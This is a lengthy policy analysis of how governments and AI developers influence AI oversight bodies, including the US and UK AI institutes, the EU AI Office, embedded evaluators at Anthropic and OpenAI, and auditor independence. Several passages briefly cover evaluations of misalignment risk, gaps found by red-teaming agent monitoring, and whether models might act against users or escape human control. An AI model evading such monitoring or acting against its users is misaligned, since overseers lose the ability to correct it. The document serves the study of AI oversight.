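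NIST lists later publications too, including a report on another Z.ai model, advice on handling incidents during AI training and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying the institute has stopped publishing its research. But every report on a particular model since the June instruction has covered a Chinese one. The last full report on an American model in NIST's list appears to date from the Biden administration, so public reporting on American models had mostly stopped before anyone ordered a pause.

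Security concerns alone don't explain this pattern well, because the Kimi K3 report includes much the same kind of hacking information that officials might want to keep from attackers. Other possible explanations include differences in access, since anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, whereas American companies share their closed models under agreements that may restrict publication. Reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models also suit the administration. None of the published documents shows which reason mattered most.

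When the institute stays silent, developers can also end up reporting its findings. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models over their hacking abilities, Anthropic said the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. NIST's list contains no report on those tests, so the public heard the favourable judgement from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

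### Fall's resignation and the questions from Congress

Chris Fall resigned in July after three months as director. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* gives no reason for his departure. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, but the department did not mention a short term when it introduced Fall as the next director in April. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that he left after the dispute over Anthropic's export controls, but the timing alone is not evidence that the dispute caused his resignation. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

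Members of both parties asked the administration to let the institute work. In *CAISI Letter*, sent on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and another White House official to allow the institute to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings helped outside researchers and made businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models. In August, Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the deleted testing agreements and the blocked reports. He also complained that the institute no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan had called for such tests.

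Khanna's letter is weaker evidence about Fall, because it first describes him as having resigned and then cites press reports that the White House had ousted both directors. No public evidence settles whether he resigned or was ousted.

In November, ABC News published an Associated Press report that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute.

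The table sorts these events by what is publicly known about their causes.

| Event | Who acted | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to resign over Christiano, 2024 | NIST staff | A staff campaign, according to anonymous sources; it failed |
| New names, 2025 and 2026 | Lutnick and Trump | Open decisions by superiors |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | The White House or Commerce | Pressure from superiors, for a disputed reason |
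| Deletion of testing agreements, May 2026 | Commerce | No known cause |
| Pause in model reports, June 2026 | White House officials | Pressure from superiors, according to anonymous sources |
| Letters from Congress, June and August 2026 | Budd and Khanna | Public pressure on the institute's superiors, in favour of publication |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Fall | No known cause |
| Informal reporting line, by November 2026 | Unnamed officials | Pressure from superiors, according to anonymous sources |

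The only public pressure in 2026 came from people who wanted the institute to publish more. The officials overseeing it did not need a campaign to influence it, because they already controlled its jobs, its website and the release of its reports. An official can replace a director with a phone call, without the public contest an activist investor faces in a proxy fight, so outsiders depend on leaks to find out what happened.

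### Election spending

AI companies and their investors can also put indirect pressure on government institutes by helping to elect the legislators who decide the institutes' funding and powers. Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter AI regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, with large contributions from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In the Illinois Democratic primaries for the House in early 2026, an affiliate of Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a group that received money from Anthropic's donation supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a primary challenge. These candidates had other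 supporters and advantages, so it is unclear how many votes the spending changed. It may have more effect on legislators who fear becoming targets. But the spending does not always threaten an institute's budget, since OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger US institute while its president was funding a campaign for looser rules.

### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similarly weak legal position but much more money and influence. It is part of a government department, so ministers can reorganise it or change its leadership. They changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, four months before the US government dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute.

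ABC News puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer, which includes the American loan, says the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both budget comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

The British institute's leadership has also changed, but the government has explained the latest change. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. A year later Jade Leung gave up two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office attributed this to personal circumstances, and there is no public sign that anyone forced her out. Leung stayed on as vice-chair while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

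The UK institute's work is also easier to find in public. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute discovered and none from the US institute, which tested some of the same models and may have reported its findings privately. The UK institute's budget is easier to defend because officials can point to specific discoveries.

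Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which is hard to arrange without the developer's help. A developer that dislikes a report could provide less access next time. British ministers might then have to choose between defending the report and keeping a good relationship with the developer.

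### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it is no more separate from its political superiors than the other two. But the EU's AI Act backs its work with legal powers. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and, since August 2026, fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

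Companies and governments put the EU's AI Office under heavy pressure over its code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners. In April 2025 the US government sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the act. The Commission refused the pause and published the code on 10 July, about ten weeks late. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

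That November, however, the Commission proposed to delay the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. Businesses had asked for a delay, but the technical standards companies needed were also running late, so it is hard to say how much the campaign mattered. The code's successive drafts are public, so anyone can see which requirements became weaker, but there is no public record of what the US institute wrote before officials paused its reports.

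### Whether closeness to power helps or harms

Some people welcome the US institute's reported link to the White House, arguing that an AI testing body closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Britain's experience gives this argument some support. Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, made AI safety a personal priority and gave the British institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023. Leung could later take technical findings straight to the prime minister's office, and Transformer credits the British institute with influencing regulators and the national cybersecurity agency.

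The US institute shows that independent testing can do little good without such access. Its staff tested Anthropic's models days before the export controls took effect, but Transformer found that the result had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over instead. Transformer's main funder supports work on AI safety, which may make the publication more likely to see the institute as neglected, but its account is consistent with the institute's lack of legal authority.

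Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal makes this more plausible, since his successors know how quickly a director can be removed and may soften unwelcome findings without being told to.

Britain may also be a misleading comparison, because most of the leading developers it tests are American. A critical report on OpenAI would do much less political damage to a British minister than to an American president who wants US AI companies to dominate the world. An institute's closeness to the head of government is probably most dangerous where that leader has the most to lose from honest findings.

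If the US institute's money and staff grew after it moved closer to the White House, and officials began to follow its test results in decisions such as export controls, closeness would have brought real benefits, which would support the first argument. A friendly president could not deliver all of this alone, because Congress sets the main budget.

To test for political interference, an investigator would need to compare an institute's drafts with what it published and count the reports that never appeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute finishes ten reports on American models, five of them favourable, and officials release five, of which four are favourable. This would be only weak evidence of interference, because random selection would release at least four favourable reports about 10 per cent of the time. The evidence would be much stronger if officials released 16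 of 20 favourable reports and only 4 of 20 unfavourable ones, since random selection would produce an imbalance that large about once in 5,500 attempts.

Even with the larger sample, the delay could have an innocent explanation, because unfavourable reports may describe security holes that a company needs time to fix. If that is the reason, officials can be expected to publish the reports once the holes are closed, and to treat companies on bad terms with the president the same way as his allies.

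Joint tests offer another check, because British staff would know if their American colleagues had removed a shared finding. But only people inside government can see the unpublished reports. A congressional committee or the Commerce Department's inspector general could ask for them and publish the totals without revealing dangerous details.

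## Outside evaluators and their dependence on AI companies

No minister can dismiss a private evaluator, but evaluators need an AI developer's permission to examine its unreleased models or internal records. The developer also usually reads their reports before anyone else. It can therefore influence an evaluation through ordinary contract terms, without a public campaign and often without a visible dispute.

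### How an outside evaluation works

Some staff from the nonprofit research lab Transluce have six weeks inside OpenAI's offices from early December 2026, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour in its models.

The evaluation could not start until OpenAI agreed to it. Kalkar and colleagues explain that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer opts in or commissions one. A developer that expects harsh treatment from one organisation can approach another, and outsiders may never know. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but a company could use the same right to keep out a persistent critic.

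OpenAI also decides what the team sees. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, along with selected internal tests and records. OpenAI may refuse requests for more. Transluce has kept the right to say publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined to provide and how that affected its conclusions.

Six weeks is long by earlier standards. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release, one reported more than three weeks and another more than two. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, so tests of the finished version could not have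 prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A short deadline also helps a developer with something to hide, because an evaluator who notices something odd in the last week can only report a suspicion.

Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that in 2025 it received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their own money. These donors can't direct its research, but they could stop giving. Other evaluators charge the developer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

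OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work if the pilot goes badly. There is no sign that OpenAI has used this prospect to influence the findings, but the evaluators know about it, so it could influence them even if OpenAI never mentions it.

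A developer can also hire an evaluator's staff or buy the whole organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly declined and later became one of OpenAI's four assessors.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that each leading AI company should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

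Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to growing public and political pressure. They cite a series of security breaches by AI agents and a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI was also rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others.

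The incidents may have persuaded some executives without any campaign. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both companies had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and that several researchers and industry leaders had come to favour slowing AI development. Amodei was one of them. Public pressure probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse what its main competitor had just offered, but the timing doesn't show how much of OpenAI's response was due to pressure and how much to genuine alarm.

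Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also argued that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

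Gyges is right about authority, and the social ties are a weakness. But an evaluator that a company can expel is still of some use if it is allowed to publish, because expelling it would attract attention and suggest that the company had something to hide. The dispute that followed was about whether evaluators could publish freely.

### The dispute over publishing

Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposed safeguard was to have company employees watch the evaluators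 work. Another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second proposal would protect secrets, but it could make evaluators more dependent on developers. An organisation with staff for only one or two teams would have to rely on one or two developers for access, and losing one would take away much of its work.

Another Reuters source said that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. According to Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information.

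Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The negotiations were already under way, so the news coverage may have had little effect on the final terms.

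OpenAI did not announce its own arrangements until 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

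The table compares four sets of terms.

| Evaluation | Access | What the company may hold back | What the evaluator may reveal about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review | METR stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's review of Anthropic, 5 November | Internal risk report and extensive other data | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
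| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models, tests and records | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and missing evidence limit the conclusions |

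The last column matters most when relations are bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of its agreement. Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users. If a later report is inconclusive, readers will at least know one reason why.

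### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published a critical review in October under the strictest terms in the table. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced the new access, so it relied entirely on the company's internal report.

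METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic did not remove anything from the review. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and says that none of its conclusions changed. However, Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of how serious the missing examples are.

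The review is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate harsh criticism of its methods. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a worse finding, because METR agreed with the main claim and a veto would have been embarrassing if it leaked. METR also knew about the veto while writing the review, and a redaction statement can't show whether that made METR more cautious.

Cotra argues for publishing much more of the evidence itself. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a company has met a standard. If the evidence stays private, outside researchers can't find errors in the evaluator's judgement or develop better standards. Brundage and colleagues in effect reply that many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would publish a shorter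 version of the report and give the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Each argument is strong for some kinds of evidence. Instructions for defeating a safeguard should stay private, but a company could often describe how its monitoring failed without explaining how to repeat the failure.

METR has had more material for other reviews, but this did not make it noticeably less critical. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's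 own early warning threshold.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know which records exist and which tests went badly. On 9 October 2026, while the talks over publishing continued, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

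OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

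If OpenAI is right, it disciplined the researchers for how they handled information, which any employer may do. If Korbak is right, the company dismissed at least one person for having contact with an evaluator, which his job required. An investigator could test the two accounts by comparing the messages with the written rules in force at the time and checking how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. Without those records, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

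On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported several gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. The dismissals therefore do not show that the company suppressed METR's findings. The case also involves only three people, too few to show how most of OpenAI's staff deal with evaluators.

It may still affect how staff behave, whichever side is right. An employee who isn't sure when helping an evaluator becomes mishandling information now has a reason to say less. OpenAI's terms for Apollo could add to this caution. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee may worry that Apollo's request for confirmation will reveal who talked.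 Apollo is at least allowed to say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### What happens when the auditor's pay changes

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and the plants traditionally chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the others with the old one.

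Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they visited also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, probably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings.

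The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment mattered by itself. A study of credit ratings isolates the effect of payment better. In the early 1970s, companies that issued bonds paid the rating agency Moody's, while investors still paid its competitor Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

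Even an honest evaluator can feel this pressure. In a made-up example, a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and both expect the work to continue for four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing all that work from 10 to 40 per cent, its expected cost to the evaluator is 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million, more than a year's fee. If someone other than the developer assigns the work and pays the same fee whatever the report says, the expected cost falls to zero.

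Independent payment would probably make AI evaluators more willing to report bad news, but the size of the effect could be very different from that in the Gujarat experiment. Technicians in Gujarat could catch false reports by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but there is often no agreed answer about whether an AI model is safe, so it would be hard to pay evaluators for accuracy. Most AI developers can also still refuse an audit, while plants in Gujarat had to accept one.

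### Remedies and new laws

Each of the main remedies takes one decision away from the developer and leaves it others.

| Remedy | What the developer loses | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The power to reward or punish an evaluator through its fee | Choose the evaluator and restrict access |
| Assignment by a third party | The choice of a lenient evaluator | Restrict access and delay the work |
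| Right to publish | The power to block a finding | Withhold evidence and refuse future work |
| Registration | The use of unqualified or conflicted evaluators, if the rules are strict | Refuse evaluation altogether |
| Required audits | The option of refusing every auditor | Choose among auditors, unless the law assigns them |

Pooled funding alone would be a fairly weak safeguard. A developer that can't cut an evaluator's fee could still give the work to someone else. If the organisation that runs the pool also assigns the evaluators, it removes both threats, as the Gujarat experiment did. But the developers would have to agree on who runs the pool, and a fund manager who wants them to keep contributing could become as cautious as an evaluator who wants another contract.

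A right to publish is cheaper and can start immediately, because it needs only a contract. Its weak point is the exception for confidential information, since someone has to decide whether a sentence contains a trade secret or is merely embarrassing. At OpenAI, Transluce can take such disputes to executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. Giving the committee the report could matter more than publishing it, because the committee, unlike the evaluators, can halt a release. But that depends on part-time directors reading a technical report closely and being willing to act on it.

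SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, lets expert bodies apply for official designation as independent verification organisations, which check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Applicants must demonstrate their expertise, independence and methods to a state agency, and Kalkar and colleagues report that they must have the designation by 2028. Under a related bill, AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems has until 2029 to join a state register. But SB 813 doesn't require developers to undergo evaluation, so a company can decline to use any of the designated organisations.

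An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, in which qualified professionals examine catastrophic risks. These developers will no longer be able to avoid criticism by declining to invite outside evaluators, but they might still look for the most agreeable auditor. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent this with standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States.

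The two states' laws could complement each other if Illinois auditors also sought California's designation. Developers would then face a mandatory audit by people whose independence a state agency had checked. Until 2028, however, outside evaluators will work mostly under contracts that developers can decline to renew.

Congress is considering a stricter rule in the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill would shift power over evaluators from developers to the department, which in April replaced the director of its own testing institute within a week. An evaluator that criticised a company the administration favoured might then worry more about losing its licence than about losing its next contract.

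## Rules that protect overseers, and the case for keeping them answerable

A law can protect an overseer in ways that a contract with a developer can't. It can fix members' terms, limit the grounds for dismissing them and guarantee their budget. Central banks have had this kind of protection for decades, and economists have measured how well it works. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that most federal officials may have little of this protection, and its reasons are also arguments against protecting AI overseers.

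### Evidence from central banks

Governments like low interest rates before an election, because the extra jobs come quickly and the extra inflation comes later. Many countries have therefore given control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers can't instruct. A speech from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, attributes many central banks' failure to control inflation in the 1970s to their exposure to political pressure.

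Legal independence doesn't stop politicians from pressuring central banks. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) tracks 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018, using regular country reports from two research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International (Binder, 2024). In an average year, about 10 per cent of the banks reportedly faced political pressure, nearly always for looser monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence also faced it frequently, and inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure.

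Binder also recorded whether each bank reportedly resisted or gave way. That is harder to judge, since a bank that cuts rates after a minister demands it may have been about to cut them anyway. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analysts' reports, and found that populist politicians were more likely than others to publicly pressure a central bank and to get interest rate concessions. They often didn't need to change the law to get them.

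The laws still seem to help. Researchers writing for Michigan State University argue that even in authoritarian countries, legal protection has helped reduce inflation and limited how much central banks lend to the government. Both findings can be true if the law restrains most politicians most of the time, but not a leader who is willing to accept the consequences of getting around it.

Analysts' reports don't cover what politicians say in private. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) documents more than 800 personal contacts between presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016, based mainly on presidents' daily schedules. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts in about five years, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years, according to the University of Maryland. The rule against dismissing the Fed's governors without cause was the same under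 both presidents, so it can't explain the difference.

A president may also call the Fed about a banking crisis without asking for anything. To separate pressure from ordinary contact, Drechsel used a well-documented case in which Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. Drechsel built this case into a statistical model to estimate the effects of pressure in general. In the estimates, pressure raised prices strongly and persistently but did not benefit the real economy. In an earlier draft, six months of pressure half as intense as Nixon's raised the price level by about 8 per cent.

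The estimate depends heavily on the Nixon years. Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, pointed out that many other shocks hit the economy in the 1970s. Drechsel allowed for government spending, technology and events abroad, but it is hard to remove all of their influence from a decade that included two oil crises.

Traders expect pressure to work, at least a little. Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the effects of political pressure on the Fed*, cites a study by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues of Donald Trump's posts criticising the Fed during his first term. They compared the prices of contracts that pay out according to future interest rates just before and just after each post. Little else happens in so short a time, so any consistent movement probably comes from the post. The expected interest rate fell, and a 2019 draft put the total effect at about 0.1 percentage points, equivalent to an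 extra 40 per cent chance of one quarter-point cut. The study measures what traders expected and doesn't establish that the Fed gave way.

An AI overseer would probably gain less than a central bank from the same legal protection. In the research on populists, financial markets could restrain politicians. Investors who expect inflation sell a country's bonds, so a leader who pressures the central bank may face a sell-off within hours. No market reacts that way when a minister pressures an AI institute. People also notice inflation eventually, but they may never learn that a safety report was softened.

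### Two Supreme Court rulings on dismissal

Removal protection means that members can be dismissed only for stated causes or through a set procedure. For 90 years, the US Congress could give this protection to the heads of many federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners with seven-year terms. A president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

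In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed a Supreme Court precedent from 1935. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent and decided against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the majority considered all of these executive powers.

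Dozens of other federal commissions have similar protections, which are now on weak legal ground, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Federal Reserve is the exception so far. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as the Slaughter ruling, five of the nine Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her case continues.

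The majority rejected the government's argument that courts couldn't review the president's reasons at all, and that almost any reason would do. It held that "cause" requires a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise any misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would have this in mind whenever they voted. Cook was also entitled to see the evidence and answer it before losing her post, but she had not been given that chance.

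The justices didn't decide whether the allegation against Cook is true or would be a good enough cause to remove her, so the White House could try again. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and ordered her to attend a hearing, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and the head of another agency, whom he also appointed. In November Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision Trump had already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The lawyer said Cook would consider attending if the White House changed the committee's membership and gave her time to study the evidence. The hearing's new date is 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer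 Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

The strongest removal protection in the federal government has kept Cook in office for well over a year. She has still faced a public accusation, a lawsuit and a hearing before people who work for her opponent, and a less determined official might have resigned in the first week.

### What the rulings mean for a future AI regulator

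A federal AI agency that licensed models, wrote binding rules or took developers to court would almost certainly exercise executive power. Under the Slaughter ruling, a president could dismiss its leaders for blocking a model's release. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies might keep their protection from removal if they resemble an institution from the country's founding, as the Fed resembles the first national banks. An AI agency would probably struggle to meet that test, because no institution from the 1790s looks much like an AI regulator.

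Congress may have more freedom with a body that can't give orders. In the Slaughter ruling, the Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue from "investigative and informative" powers, which may help Congress do its own work. The Court also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it. Lawmakers could probably create a testing body that reports to them and keep the president from dismissing its head. But that body could only publish its findings, and someone the president can dismiss would have to act on them. So American law makes it hard to give one federal body both secure members and the power to stop a release.

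The court also left open whether officials who work under a department head, as the director of the US institute does, can still receive some protection from removal. The institute, which lost two directors in 2026, therefore can't count on that protection.

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways for Congress to limit a president's influence without restricting dismissals. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. These rules can stop a president from getting results by dismissing opponents, but only if the law sets the right default for when a commission cannot act.

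Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four members present to act, and a president dismisses two. If developers need the commission's approval before they release a dangerous model, the release has to wait, and a president who wanted it released has gained nothing. If developers may release anything the commission hasn't blocked, the dismissals let every developer go ahead. But requiring approval also means that a president or Senate that wants to slow AI could stop all releases by leaving seats empty.

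The Slaughter ruling concerns the federal president, so it doesn't prevent states from protecting their own officials. It also doesn't affect who may remove a company's directors or a trust's members.

### Staggered boards and poison pills

Companies can protect a board by staggering its elections. If three of nine directors face election each year, a dissident who wins every contest gets three seats at the first annual meeting and a majority only at the second. Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, normally lets shareholders remove members of a staggered board between elections only for cause.

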